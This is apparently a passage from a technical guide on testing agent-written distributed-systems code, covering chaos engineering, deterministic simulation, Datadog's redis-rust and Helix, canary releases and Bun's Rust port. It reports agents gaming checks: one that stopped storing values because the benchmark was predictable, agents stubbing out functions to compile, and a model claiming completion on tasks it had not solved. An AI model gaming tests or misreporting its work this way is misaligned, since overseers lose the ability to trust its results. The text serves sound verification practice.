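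An outside test can be run without reading the code, which becomes more useful as agents write more of it. In *Building A Distributed SQL Database in 30 Days with AI*, kellabyte describes having AI write a distributed database in Rust, a language the developer had never used, and verifying its linearizability with the checker Porcupine. Ben Eggers of OpenAI said at BugBash, "Code got cheap, correctness did not." Jepsen's retrospective talk in May 2026 also stressed software quality as code generation becomes faster and cheaper.

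### Experiments on a whole system

A test cluster leaves out much of what can go wrong in production, such as forgotten dependencies, odd configuration and real customers. Chaos engineering tries to include them. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025), in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, describe a cycle of four phases, which the shop could apply as follows:

1. **Hypothesis.** Normal means that 99.5% of orders finish within two seconds and no order has more than one charge. The engineers predict that this will hold if some replies from the payment service go missing.
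2. **Experiment.** For ten minutes, they discard the first payment reply for 1% of orders. They leave another 1% alone for comparison, and software ends the experiment if too many orders fail.
3. **Analysis.** They compare the two groups with each other and with the prediction.
4. **Improvement.** If the prediction was wrong, they fix the system and repeat the experiment.

At ten orders per second, this experiment affects 60 of 6,000 orders. The agent's original code would charge all 60 customers twice. A fault this damaging should be injected in a test cluster first, and in production only after the repaired code has passed there.

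The rule for stopping the experiment also has to track the number of charges per order, because the usual graphs of errors and response times look normal. Each retry succeeds after a one-second timeout, so the affected orders still finish within two seconds.

Limiting the reach of an experiment also limits what it can find. A small experiment would miss the retry defect, for example. If the shop receives 700 orders per second and the experiment triples the payment calls for 1% of them, the payment service gets 714 calls per second instead of 700, which is still below the 1,000 it can handle. An experiment large enough to start the overload would cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so the load test on a copy of the system is a better way to find this defect.

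### Experiments that language models plan

Planning these experiments takes time and expertise. Kikuta and colleagues built ChaosEater, which uses language models to automate the whole cycle. It tests systems that run on Kubernetes, software that starts and manages programs across many machines. The models measure how the system behaves, choose what counts as normal, write scripts to check it, and pick a scenario such as a cyberattack or a Black Friday sale. An existing tool then injects the faults. If a script fails, a model edits the system's configuration, and the experiment runs again until every script passes.

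The researchers tested ChaosEater with GPT-4o on two systems, each with one weakness. The first was a single web server that they had configured never to restart after a failure. The second was Sock Shop, a demonstration store with 29 configuration files, in which only the front end lacked a spare copy. ChaosEater ran five times on each:

| System | Correct repairs | Cost per cycle | Time per cycle |
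|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 5 of 5 | $0.21 | 11 minutes |
| Sock Shop | 4 of 5 | $0.84 | 25 minutes |

Two engineers and three language models also rated one cycle for each system, and all gave every phase a positive score.

The low cost is encouraging, and newer models would probably plan better experiments. But a missing spare copy is one of the first things an experienced engineer would check, and it is visible in the configuration files without any experiment. Two systems are also too few to estimate how often ChaosEater would find a less obvious weakness. ChaosEater can change only configuration, so it could not add an idempotency key. Kikuta and colleagues also restrict it to development environments for security reasons.

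A more basic problem is that ChaosEater defines normal behavior by measuring the current system and setting thresholds that it meets. If a shop already charges some customers twice, a threshold set this way would accept the double charges. The models also write both the checks and the repairs, which carries the same risk as an agent testing its own code. A person can reduce this risk by supplying the invariants and letting the model choose the faults and write the scripts.

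### When the check is wrong

Fault tests run real programs, so the bugs they find can occur in production. But a test can inject the right fault and still miss a bug if it relies on the wrong record of what happened. In *Orkes Conductor 5.3.2*, Kingsbury (2026) tested Conductor, a system that runs multi-step workflows for other programs. Each task in a workflow reported directly to the test software when it ran. These reports revealed a bug that Conductor's own status would have hidden, because Conductor sometimes marked workflows as completed although their tasks had never run.

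Agents can exploit a weak check even without a fault. At a database workshop in October 2026, Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, described an agent that had to build the fastest possible key-value store. One version ran six times faster than anything before it, according to Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026). The benchmark computed each value from its key, so the agent had stopped storing values and recomputed them instead. Test values that the program could not predict would have exposed this.

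Checkers can have bugs too. In October 2026, Jepsen fixed a major error in one of Elle's checks. As with a specification, a team can plant a known defect, such as a lost update, to confirm that the checker reports it.

### Rare timings and runs that do not repeat

A test run may find no failures only because its conditions were too mild to trigger them. Schneider (2025), in *losing data is harder than i expected*, used Jepsen to provoke data loss in a PostgreSQL cluster that acknowledged writes before copying them to a second server, a design that can lose data when the main server crashes. How often a run caught the loss still depended on the request rate, the number of client threads and the hardware. Schneider suggests starting with a rate of 3,000 and 50 threads, and reducing the rate to 2,000 if the analysis cannot keep up.

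Some timings are too rare to reach this way. In 2026, the developers of SQLite, one of the most thoroughly tested databases, fixed a bug that had been in its code since 2010. The bug needed such exact timing that they never reproduced it naturally (Sverre, 2026, *Breaking the WAL*). To verify the fix, they had to add code that forced the bad timing. This works well for a known bug, but someone has to know where to put the code.

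A failure found in one test run may not recur in the next. Jepsen acknowledges that its tests are nondeterministic and can find errors but not prove correctness. An agent that sees one clean run after a repair therefore has only weak evidence that the repair worked. If the original failure occurs in one run out of 20 on average, the unrepaired code would pass the next run 95% of the time. By the rule of three, it takes about 60 clean runs to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

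Since December 2025, testers have been able to give Jepsen a seed that fixes its random choices (Jepsen, 2026). The same seed can produce the same requests and faults, but on real machines it doesn't control when threads pause or network packets arrive. A failure may therefore not recur unless the whole test runs in a simulator that controls this timing too.

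## Simulating the whole system deterministically

Deterministic simulation testing runs a system's real code in a simulator that controls time, scheduling, the network and the disk. A seed fixes every random choice, so a failure that occurs once in a million runs will recur whenever someone replays its seed. The method can expose the lost update and the double charge in the stock-reservation change, even when they occur only with several servers and a badly timed crash. It is much worse at exposing the overload from retries, because simulated time does not measure how fast real machines work.

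### How a simulated run works

To test the shop this way, a simulator would do the following:

1. Start two shop servers, a database and a payment service inside one process, and give them a simulated clock, network and disk.
2. Keep a list of future events, such as "this message arrives at 3 milliseconds". Run the earliest event, add any new events that it causes, and move the clock straight to the next one.
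3. Use a random-number generator that starts from the seed to choose the customers' orders, the delay of each message, and faults such as lost replies, disk errors and crashes.
4. Check the invariants after each event.
5. If an invariant fails, stop and print the seed.

Because the clock jumps from event to event, a one-second payment timeout takes no longer to simulate than a one-millisecond delay.

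The repair that holds a lock in the program's memory passed the search of thread schedules, which ran only one copy of the program. With two simulated servers and one unit in stock, some seeds will produce a run like this:

| Simulated time | Event | In stock | Sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Server 1 takes its lock and asks for the stock count | 1 | 0 |
| 1 ms | Server 2 takes its own lock and asks for the stock count | 1 | 0 |
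| 3 ms | Server 1 receives the answer, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 ms | Server 2 receives the answer, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 ms | Server 1 writes 0 and records a sale | 0 | 1 |
| 10 ms | Server 2 writes 0 and records a sale | 0 | 2 |

After the last event, units sold plus units in stock equal two instead of one, so the simulator stops. A developer or an agent can replay the run as often as needed, adding more logging each time.

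The replay is exact only while the code stays the same. If a repair changes how many random numbers the run uses, the old seed leads to different events. A clean run with the old seed is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked, and the team also needs many clean runs with new seeds.

### Where the method came from

FoundationDB, a distributed database that Apple bought in 2015, popularized the method. Its developers planned for simulation before they wrote the database. pierrez's *Correct and robust, choose both* quotes a founder recalling in 2013 that the team spent the first two weeks of the project building a new programming language, Flow. Flow lets the production code run as a simulated cluster in a single thread.

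FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* reports that the team runs tens of thousands of simulations every night, and that ten simulated seconds usually take about one real second. The team estimates that it has run the equivalent of a trillion processor-hours. This figure gives extra weight to runs with unusually severe faults, so it is not a count of actual machine hours.

One of the tests arranges records in a ring, each pointing to the next, and runs many concurrent transactions that rearrange them. Every correct transaction leaves a single ring, so a broken ring shows that two transactions interfered with each other. The engineers also competed to invent the fault that would expose the most bugs. The winner, "swizzle-clogging", stops the network connections of a random group of servers one by one over a few seconds, then restores them in a different random order.

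Determinism alone does not find bugs, because a simulator that generates only easy conditions will repeat easy runs exactly. pierrez calls it "necessary, but not sufficient". FoundationDB's developers therefore also use a technique called BUGGIFY, which makes the code itself behave awkwardly during simulation. For example, a load test might need hours to hit a 10-nanosecond gap in which two operations interfere. If the simulator sometimes pauses inside that gap, the gap becomes wider and easy to hit.

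### What the code has to look like

Code suits this method if everything unpredictable reaches it through parts that the simulator can replace. To decide whether a payment has timed out, the stock-reservation code has to read a clock that the rest of the program supplies, instead of reading the computer's clock directly. The program supplies the real clock in production and a simulated one in tests. The same applies to random numbers, network calls and disk writes.

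eatonphil (2024) gives a small example with a function that retries failed calls. The test passes in a simulated clock and makes each call fail about half the time. It moves the clock forward one millisecond at a time, for up to a simulated hour, and checks that the time that has passed fits the number of failures. If it doesn't, the test prints the seed.

Threads are harder to control because the operating system decides when each one runs, so many teams run the whole simulation on one thread. Polar Signals' *Deterministic Simulation Testing in Rust* (2025) describes a database whose main components are all single-threaded state machines. In production, a separate layer called a driver connects them to the outside world. Polar Signals could choose this design because it was starting from scratch. For existing Rust programs, the company suggests madsim, a library that replaces Tokio, the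 usual software for scheduling concurrent tasks in Rust.

Small oversights can break determinism. For example, some languages iterate over a hash table in a different order on each run. An easy way to catch such problems is to run the simulation twice with the same seed and compare the logs. If they differ, the simulation still has a source of nondeterminism.

An agent could do much of this restructuring, but changing how a mature shop handles time, threads and the network is itself a large and risky change.

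### Running unmodified software

Antithesis, a testing company, avoids the restructuring by making the computer, rather than the code, deterministic. Will Wilson, who had worked on FoundationDB's simulator, co-founded it in 2018, according to SE Radio. Customers supply their software in containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs), and Antithesis runs them all in one virtual machine. The hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machine, makes the same inputs always produce the same sequence of states.

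In *So you think you want to write a deterministic hypervisor?*, Pshenichkin explains that time was the hardest part. The hypervisor hides the real clock and computes a virtual time from the work the software has done. The obvious measure of work is the number of instructions executed, but the processor's counter is wrong about once in a trillion instructions. At three billion instructions per second, that is an error every five or six minutes. A single error can make a replay diverge, so Antithesis had to invent a workaround.

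Each virtual machine uses only one processor core, so the order of steps doesn't depend on how fast several cores run. The software can still have many threads, because the operating system switches between them. Antithesis controls this switching and can starve a chosen thread to provoke a failure. It makes up for the slower runs by giving each core of a large processor its own virtual machine and exploring different possibilities in parallel.

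The platform can also return to an earlier moment and branch from there, for example by disconnecting a server that stayed connected the first time. Users state the properties that should hold, and Antithesis searches all the branches for violations. Comparing branches that fail with branches that don't can show which event caused the failure.

The hypervisor would suit the stock-reservation change because the shop could keep its code as it is. The shop would still need a stand-in for the payment company's service and the two invariants. Antithesis also requires code compiled for x86-64 processors. Jepsen (2025) added support for running its tests inside Antithesis, which lets users replay a Jepsen failure exactly.

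### Checks inside each server

TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, has its own simulator, the VOPR. TigerBeetle's 2026 post *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* argues that tests like Jepsen's, or those in Antithesis's hypervisor, examine a database only through the answers it gives its users. The VOPR can also inspect each replica, which is one server's copy of the data.

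Replicas process the same requests in the same order, and TigerBeetle's design requires the resulting files to be identical byte for byte. Whenever a replica commits a request, the VOPR compares the replica's checksum (a short number computed from the data) with those of other replicas that have committed the same request, so it can catch a divergence before any user receives a wrong answer. In production, TigerBeetle runs versions of these checks that take less computation. A replica that detects a divergence there shuts itself down, because TigerBeetle's developers prefer an unavailable server to one that gives wrong answers.

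Access to the system's internal state also helps detect stuck replicas. With three replicas, two are enough to keep answering requests, so an external test may not reveal that the third never recovered. The VOPR checks each replica's recovery separately. For example, a replica that restarts with an undamaged log should recover without the others. Otherwise, all three might restart together after a power cut and wait for one another forever.

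A shop could apply the idea on a smaller scale by comparing its order table with the payment stand-in's charges throughout a run, not just at the end. But checks based on the design can include the designers' mistaken assumptions, and TigerBeetle's worst surprise came from an outside test, described below.

### Datadog's redis-rust

The monitoring company Datadog has used simulation to direct coding agents. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, is the company's own account of two systems that agents built. The first, redis-rust, imitates Redis, a widely used in-memory data store. One agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.5, produced a working server after a few hours of discussion about the architecture.

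The server compiled and passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong. Its error messages, for instance, looked reasonable but differed from those of Redis. The engineers then added checks one at a time, each in response to something the earlier ones could not establish:

| Check | Why the engineers added it |
|---|---|
| A simple in-memory table that compares every reply | Passing tests had hidden wrong replies |
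| Deterministic simulation with faults | The table could not exercise code that depends on timing |
| TLA+ specifications of how servers share data | The simulation needed invariants to check |
| Proofs with Kani, within set bounds | Merging different copies of the data needed a mathematical guarantee |
| A linearizability checker with one, three and five servers | The system had to behave correctly as a whole |
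| Redis's official test suite | Replies had to match those of Redis |
| A shadow cluster that received the same traffic as a real Redis cluster | The earlier checks all used synthetic traffic |

The shadow cluster ran in staging, an internal environment that resembles production. There redis-rust was about as fast as Redis but used eight times as much memory. One reason was that it reserved 512 buffers of 8 kilobytes each at startup, a setting that suited a small benchmark. The correctness checks could not have revealed this, because every reply was right. Once the agent could see the memory measurements, it made three changes within minutes and reduced memory use by 87%, which should put redis-rust roughly level with Redis.

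The project's documentation is more cautious than the company's post. In *redis-rust*, nerdsane calls it a research project and warns against using it in place of Redis. The linearizability checker found no violations with three or five servers, but the system does not guarantee linearizability across servers. According to the documentation, the copies converge quickly under light load, but violations may appear under heavy load or on slow machines. The project's automated tests ignore these violations. The clean result with five servers therefore reflects the light load more than the design.

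### Helix

Datadog's second system, Helix, imitates Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs. Several agents worked on it, mainly Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This time the engineers stated the invariants first, such as when a message counts as safely stored, when readers may see it, and what a crash at each point may destroy. Keles and colleagues estimate that this took two to three times the mental effort of writing the code.

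The agents' first version again compiled and passed its unit tests, but the company said it "lacked rigor". The engineers then required deterministic simulation of every component. Each run took about five seconds and injected network, disk and server faults into the production code.

One run exposed a way to lose data. Helix has a write-ahead log, a file in which it records each change first so that it can recover after a crash. New entries wait in memory until Helix has forced them onto the disk. The agents' code did this in the wrong order:

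1. Helix held a segment of the log in memory.
2. It removed the segment from memory before the disk had confirmed the write.
3. The simulator made the disk write fail.
4. Helix never retried the write, and the data was gone.

The fix was copy-on-write, which leaves the original in place while the program works on a copy. The faulty order does no harm on a healthy disk, so the unit tests passed. Keles and colleagues admit that a reviewer might have spotted the bug "on a good day". The simulator found it in seconds and gave the agent an exact sequence to replay.

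The target was 500 seeds per component, which take about 42 minutes to run one after another at five seconds each. When every component passed, Datadog increased the total to 10 million seeds across all components, which would take one processor more than a year and a half, or a thousand processors about 14 hours. The engineers then tested the whole system against three invariants: readers can get every acknowledged message, their position in the stream only moves forward, and a change of leading server loses no writes.

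Datadog also used the simulations to check changes the agents made to speed up Helix, keeping a change only if all the simulations still passed and throughput improved. Helix reached about 93% of the disk's maximum speed. In staging, it handled about 10,000 messages per second, with a typical delay for senders of 22 milliseconds, compared with 116 milliseconds for the existing Kafka cluster.

Helix was still being rolled out from staging to production when Anthropic published *How Datadog built a “universal machine tool” for Claude Code* (2026), a customer story from July. The story reports that Helix worked within a few days, but that preparing it for production took far longer and needed several people. Datadog's engineers had also spent a year building an earlier system by hand, using formal modeling and simulation, so a team without that experience may do less well. Both accounts come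 from companies that have a commercial interest in the products they describe.

### Resonate's three attempts

Resonate makes software that lets long-running programs survive crashes. In *The Prompt Is the Platform* (Tornow, 2026), its founder describes three ways of having an agent build the same kind of server. In each case the agent started from an abstract specification that assumed no particular database.

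Resonate first asked the agent to write a server in Rust on top of PostgreSQL. The server passed basic tests and worked when nothing went wrong, but it broke under concurrency, process failure and network failure. In the second approach, a person worked with the agent to write a more concrete specification that included the tables, the queries and the boundaries of each transaction. The agent could then build a production system, but the person had made most of the design decisions.

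Resonate changed the order of work for a version built on the messaging system NATS. The agent first built a prototype in a deterministic simulator and revised it there until it passed randomized tests. It then wrote the concrete specification from the prototype, and the production code from the specification.

The simulator, written in Python, imitates the parts of NATS that the server needs. One is a key-value store, which normally returns the latest value for a key but is allowed to return an older one. Suppose a key has held "foo" (version 0), "bar" (version 1) and "baz" (version 2), and a stale read returns "foo" and version 0. The program discovers that the value is out of date only when it tries to write, because the store accepts an update only if the version the program read is still current. The simulator's seed determines which reads are stale.

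The simulator also keeps a trace with information that the program never receives. In Tornow's example, the server reads a task's result as "pending", and the trace records that this read was stale and the result was already "settled". An agent that sees only a broken invariant has to guess the cause, but the trace shows it which server decision relied on stale data. The agent may use this information to understand the failure, but the server's code must not depend on it, because the real NATS doesn't provide it.

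Randomized tests don't justify Tornow's claim that the algorithm was known to be correct by the time the agent wrote the specification. The production code is also a separate program from the one in the simulator, so it needs its own fault tests. The simulated store, as Tornow presents it, never loses an acknowledged write, but NATS did in Kingsbury's power-failure tests.

None of these projects isolates the effect of simulation. Resonate changed the underlying system as well as the process. kellabyte's first two attempts at an agent-built database failed because of concurrency bugs, and the third succeeded with a different model as well as persistent linearizability testing. The cases do show that agents can use an exact, repeatable failure to correct code that had passed its earlier tests.

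### What ten million clean runs prove

If 10 million runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about one in 3.3 million runs, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This bound can't be converted into failures per day in production, since faults are far more common in the simulator than there. It also holds only for the simulator's distribution of runs, so it doesn't cover conditions the simulator never generates.

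TigerBeetle learned this from a bug in its query engine. The company's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains that four of its roughly 20 randomized testing programs, including the VOPR, ran queries, but all four missed the bug. Kingsbury exposed it when he tested the database with Jepsen and a query that should have returned a recorded transfer returned nothing.

The search had two conditions, an account and a label. For each condition, the database has a list of matching transfers in order of time, and it looks for transfers on both lists. Suppose the account's transfers occurred at times 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the labeled ones at 30 and 70. Because the second list starts at 30, the database skips ahead to 30 in the first list. After a skip like this, the faulty code could treat a list as finished when there was more to read.

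The VOPR never caused a skip. To make results easy to check, its developers had prepared the queries in advance and made every transfer match exactly one of them. A transfer that met one of a query's conditions therefore met the others too, so the lists always held the same transfers. The bug appeared easily when the developers switched to random transfers and queries and compared the results with a detailed model of the database.

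Severe faults can hide bugs too. Turso is rewriting the database SQLite in Rust and relies heavily on simulation. In *An adventure in writing compatible systems*, Costa reports that every Turso database that grew past 1 gigabyte failed SQLite's integrity check. The simulator missed this because it injected faults into every run, and the faults stopped each run before its database became that large. If each megabyte written carries a 1% chance that a fault ends the run, only about one run in 23,000 reaches 1,000 megabytes.

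Once the team added runs without faults, the failure appeared every time, but Turso's own checks still didn't detect it. Turso's developers hadn't known that SQLite requires a special page at the 1-gigabyte mark, so neither their code nor their checks accounted for it. Costa concludes in *The Wonders of AI* that a simulator catches bugs only in the combinations it generates.

Before trusting a simulator, a reviewer can think of the rarest situation they can, check whether the simulator can produce it, and note how long that takes. Gabriela Moreira, who runs the specification company Quint, proposed this test at the BugBash conference, and Francoeur (2026) summarizes it in *A Look Back on BugBash 2026*. For the shop, the situation might be two customers on different servers buying the last unit while one payment reply goes missing and that customer's server restarts. If thousands of seeds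 never produce this situation, their clean results don't show whether the code handles it.

### Time and capacity

The simulator sets how long each operation takes. If the payment stand-in always responds after 200 simulated milliseconds, whether it receives ten orders per second or ten thousand, the retry defect never causes an overload.

If the tester gives the stand-in a queue and a limited capacity, as in a load test, a two-second pause can start the same endless overload, and the team can replay it from a seed to study it. This helps find feedback loops, as the simulator MESSI does, but the result is only as accurate as the assumed capacity.

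Contention inside a machine is even harder to reproduce. The Microsoft 365 gateways failed because many threads competed for one lock on servers with many cores. A single-threaded simulation has no such competition, and threads on a single core take turns. FoundationDB therefore also runs nightly performance tests on real clusters, with databases of up to billions of records. These tests use the same code as the simulations to define their traffic, so a team that has built a simulator has already built part of a load test.

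### When the harness is wrong

Datadog's engineers call their whole set of checks a harness. They acknowledge that if its invariants are incomplete, an agent can satisfy all of them with code that does the wrong thing, and the clean results will make everyone more confident. They therefore compare the harness with production, using measurements, logs and traces to find where the running system behaves differently from the simulation. They then correct the invariants or add the missing condition.

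The answer worked for redis-rust's memory use, which was easy to see on a graph. Datadog also sells the kind of product that this answer calls for. The main weakness is that production data show a problem only after it has occurred, and only if someone measures the right thing. A double charge would not show up on the usual graphs, so the shop could notice it only by checking the same invariant that was missing from the harness.

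## Choosing the checks and releasing the change in stages

Running all these checks on every change would cost more than most failures do. A reviewer can choose among them by asking what the change touches, how bad the worst outcome could be, and whether anyone could undo it. Some defects will get past even well-chosen checks, so a team should also release risky changes to a few users first.

### Questions about the change

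The parts of the system that a change touches determine which failures it can cause:

| The change touches | Likely failures | A good first check |
|---|---|---|
| Data that several requests write | Lost updates | A search of schedules with two requests for one record |
| Locks | Deadlocks, long waits under load | A schedule search, then a load test |
| Retries or timeouts | Repeated actions, endless overload | A lost reply, then a load test with a pause |
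| Queues or caches | Backlogs, a flooded database | A load test that starts with an empty cache |
| The database schema | Old and new code that disagree about the data | Both versions running on one database |
| Recovery code | Half-finished or repeated work | Killing the process after each step |

The length of the diff is a poor guide to how much checking a change needs. If an agent rewords the shop's "sold out" message, the existing tests and a look at the page are enough. The change touches nothing in the table, and the worst outcome is a clumsy sentence that the team can correct in minutes.

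Now suppose the agent adds an "only 3 left" message that reads the stock count whenever someone views a product. The diff may be just as short. But if the shop takes 700 orders per second and shoppers view 50 products per order, the database must handle 35,000 more queries per second, so this change needs a load test.

In the stock-reservation change, the more frequent failures do less harm. The shop can refund a double charge and apologize for an oversold item. The overload from retries is much rarer, but at 700 orders per second and $20 per order, ten minutes of it would hold up $8.4 million in sales. That justifies the most demanding check. Outcomes that nobody can undo, such as deleted records or leaked addresses, also justify it, even if they seem very unlikely.

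### What each method can find

This table rates each method against the four classes of failure. The ratings are judgments based on the cases in the earlier sections, not measurements.

| Method | Ordering | Overload | Partial failure | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test with a realistic stand-in | Only orders the author suspects | None | Good | None |
| Race detector | Data races only | None | None | None |
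| Schedule search | Good | None | Limited | Limited |
| Load test | Only if the gap is long | Good | Limited, unless it adds faults | Good |
| Model-checked specification | Good | Poor | Good | Good, for the parts it includes |
| Fault injection | Limited | Limited, unless it adds load | Good | Limited |
| Deterministic simulation | Good | Depends on assumed capacities | Good | Good, for the parts it includes |
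| Canary release | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |

The methods also differ in cost and in how much a clean result proves:

| Method | Cost | Can the team replay a failure? | What a clean result shows | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Low | Yes | The code handles this case | Cases nobody thought of |
| Race detector | Low | Not always, but it names both accesses | No data races in the code that ran | Data outside the program's memory |
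| Schedule search | Moderate | Yes | No order within the bounds fails this test | Other inputs and other machines |
| Load test | High | Seldom exactly | The system copes with this traffic, data and hardware | Conditions that never coincided |
| Specification | Moderate with an agent | Yes, as a list of steps | The design works at the sizes and with the failures in the model | Speed, capacity, and code that departs from the design |
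| Fault injection | Moderate | Yes for a planned fault, seldom for a random one | The system survives these faults at these moments | Other combinations and timings |
| Deterministic simulation | High for existing code | Yes, from the seed | No failure among the runs it generated | Real capacity, and conditions it never generates |
| Canary release | Low, but customers bear the failures | Seldom | Errors did not rise much during this period | Peaks, lost capacity, and harm nobody measures |

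Three of the tests described earlier are enough to expose the three defects in the stock-reservation change: the unit test that withholds the payment reply, the schedule search with two reservations, and the load test with a two-second pause.

The load test should come last, because fixing the lost update with a lock can create a new problem under load. The team can skip the race detector, since the stock count is in a database, and it doesn't need to build a simulator for four steps. If the shop later adds refunds, split deliveries and gift cards to the same code, a specification would be worth writing.

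### Who should write the invariants and hold the checks

The people responsible for the outcome should write the most important invariants. At the shop, these are the people who deal with customers when it oversells an item or charges someone twice. They know that an order must have at most one charge, even if they can't read the code. An agent can propose more invariants and write most of the test code.

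The agent that wrote the change should not be its only judge, because it can repeat its own misunderstanding in the tests or exploit a weak test. Jarmak recommends treating an agent's claim to be finished only as a sign that the work is ready to check. In 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks, one model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of its tasks. Jarmak also distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that can stop the change. A load test is of the first kind if anyone can still merge the change after it fails.

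To keep the agent from judging its own code, someone else has to approve any edit to the invariants and load-test settings, though the agent can read them. The final run takes place on a machine the agent doesn't control, with seeds and inputs it hasn't seen. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes a similar separation at Spotify, where the automated checks run in an environment kept apart from the company's coding agent, Honk.

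The judge can be another agent, but two agents that run the same model may miss the same bugs. If each of two reviewers misses a fifth of the bugs, only 4% get past both when their misses are independent, compared with 20% when they always miss the same ones.

A judge also needs a way to report that it has too little evidence. A Claude Code plugin for modernizing old software runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and plants defects to see whether the tests catch them. According to *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026), the plugin's verdict can be "proven", "partly proven" (with a list of what is missing), or "not proven".

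### Shadow traffic

In a shadow test, the new version receives a copy of each production request, but customers get the old version's answers, so a wrong answer from the new version harms no one. The team compares the two sets of answers. Real traffic contains combinations that nobody would script. Datadog's shadow cluster for redis-rust exposed memory use that the correctness checks had missed.

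A shadow copy of the stock-reservation code must not charge real cards or reduce the real stock, so it needs a stand-in for the payment service and its own database, which starts as a copy of the real one. If many customers want the same item, the copied requests overlap much as the originals did, so the shadow database can lose an update. To detect this, the team must compare stock counts and sales as well as responses. The stand-in must also be able to lose replies and run out of capacity, as in the earlier tests.

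Some differences are harmless, because order numbers, timestamps and the order of search results can change between two runs of the same code. To measure how often this happens, the team can also send the requests to two copies of the old version. If those copies give different answers to 0.3% of requests, the same rate for the new version is probably fine, but a rate of 2% needs investigation.

### Canaries

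A canary release gives the new version to a small share of real users first, say 1%, and increases the share in stages if nothing goes wrong. The team should compare the canary's errors with those of users on the old version during the same hours, since error rates change through the day. Newly started servers also have empty caches, so to keep the comparison fair, the team should restart some of the servers running the old version at the same time.

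The canary needs enough requests to show a difference. The formula that gave the size of a study comparing agents' changes with people's also applies here, with the old and new error rates in place of the two incident rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% at the 5% significance level, each group needs about 23,500 requests. The table adds other cases, and its last column assumes a steady 100 requests per second, of which the canary gets 1%:

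| Old error rate | New error rate | Requests in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | about 160 | 3 minutes |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 6.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 | 2.7 days |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.6 million | 19 days |

A canary therefore catches a badly broken change almost immediately but is slow to reveal a small rise in errors. Comparing the canary with all other users, instead of a group of equal size, reduces the 23,500 to about 15,700.

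The team may need more requests than the formula gives, because the formula treats requests as independent. One customer with an unusual basket may have 20 requests fail in a row. If each customer sends 20 requests and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, the team needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many requests, or about 68,000. Checking the results repeatedly also makes false alarms more common. A team that checks ten times during the canary and stops at the first significant difference will stop about 19% of harmless changes, instead of the 5% it would stop with a single check. That may be acceptable, because a false alarm only delays a release.

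All these numbers assume that the failure counts as an error. A double charge doesn't, since the customer sees a successful order. Suppose the shop has 100,000 orders a day, sends 1% of them to the canary, and loses one payment reply in 10,000. Even if someone counts the charges, the canary has to run for about 30 days to have a 95% chance of catching one double charge, while the unit test catches the bug on every run.

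### Why some defects pass any canary

The overload from retries may be impossible during the early stages of a release. Suppose the old code tries each payment once, the new code tries up to three times, and a share f of orders use the new code. If every attempt times out, 700 orders per second produce

700 × (1 + 2f)

calls per second. The payment service can handle 1,000, so the overload can sustain itself only if f is above about 21%. Stages at 1%, 5% and 20% are safe whatever happens to the payment service. A stage at 50% is vulnerable, but it fails only if the service pauses during it. If long pauses occur once a month on average, a 24-hour stage has about a 3% chance of including one. The shop will probably finish the rollout without a problem and have the outage weeks later.

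Healthy servers can hide other defects. If the canary runs on 1% of the servers and all of those fail, the old servers take over their traffic, and each one's load rises by only about 1%. After the rollout, no old servers remain, so a failing server passes its traffic to others with the same defect. The faulty update behind the Microsoft 365 outage likewise got through a rollout of several weeks.

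A team can make its canary more demanding by running one stage through the busiest hours of the week, sending the canary servers more than their normal share of traffic, and shutting some of them down. These measures test the limits of each server but not those of a shared database or payment service, so the team still needs the load test.

### Feature flags and rollback

A rollback returns users to the old version, but reinstalling it may take many minutes. Teams therefore often put risky behavior behind a feature flag, a setting that turns the behavior on or off without a new installation.

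In the retry example, the payment service recovers much faster if the team turns off retries early. Ten seconds of overload leave about 11,000 calls waiting. If the team turns off retries then, new calls fall to 700 per second, and the service clears the backlog in about 37 seconds. After ten minutes of overload, the backlog is about 660,000 calls and takes 37 minutes to clear, unless the team discards it.

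Turning off the new code doesn't undo what it has already done, such as charging customers twice. Switching back to the old code also works only if it can read the data the new code wrote. When a change replaces a database column, a safe order is to add the new column, write to both columns, switch reads to the new one, and delete the old one only when nobody expects to roll back.

Rollback becomes harder as other changes build on the new version. If a team merges 20 changes each working day, about 1,300 will have followed a change that is three months old, and some may depend on it. Going back to the version before it would also remove three months of security fixes. A feature flag can keep the old behavior available for longer, but only if the team keeps testing the code with the flag off. If a defect may stay dormant for months, the team should plan to write a new fix under pressure rather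 than rely on rollback.

### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

Two large rewrites by agents in 2026 used opposite release methods. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program acts as a specification, though agents tend to miss its hidden behavior.

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator and about 64 simultaneous copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines of code from Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so the account is not neutral.

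Sumner replaced everything at once to avoid writing temporary code that joined the two languages. To check that the two versions were equivalent, Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing test suite, which could test either version because it is written in TypeScript. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million assertions. The whole suite passed on six platforms before the merge, and Sumner made sure that no tests had been skipped or deleted.

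For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults. Reviewers saw only the diff, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found code that freed memory while another library was still using it, although the code compiled and looked plausible. At first, when Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

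The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Sumner explains four of them:

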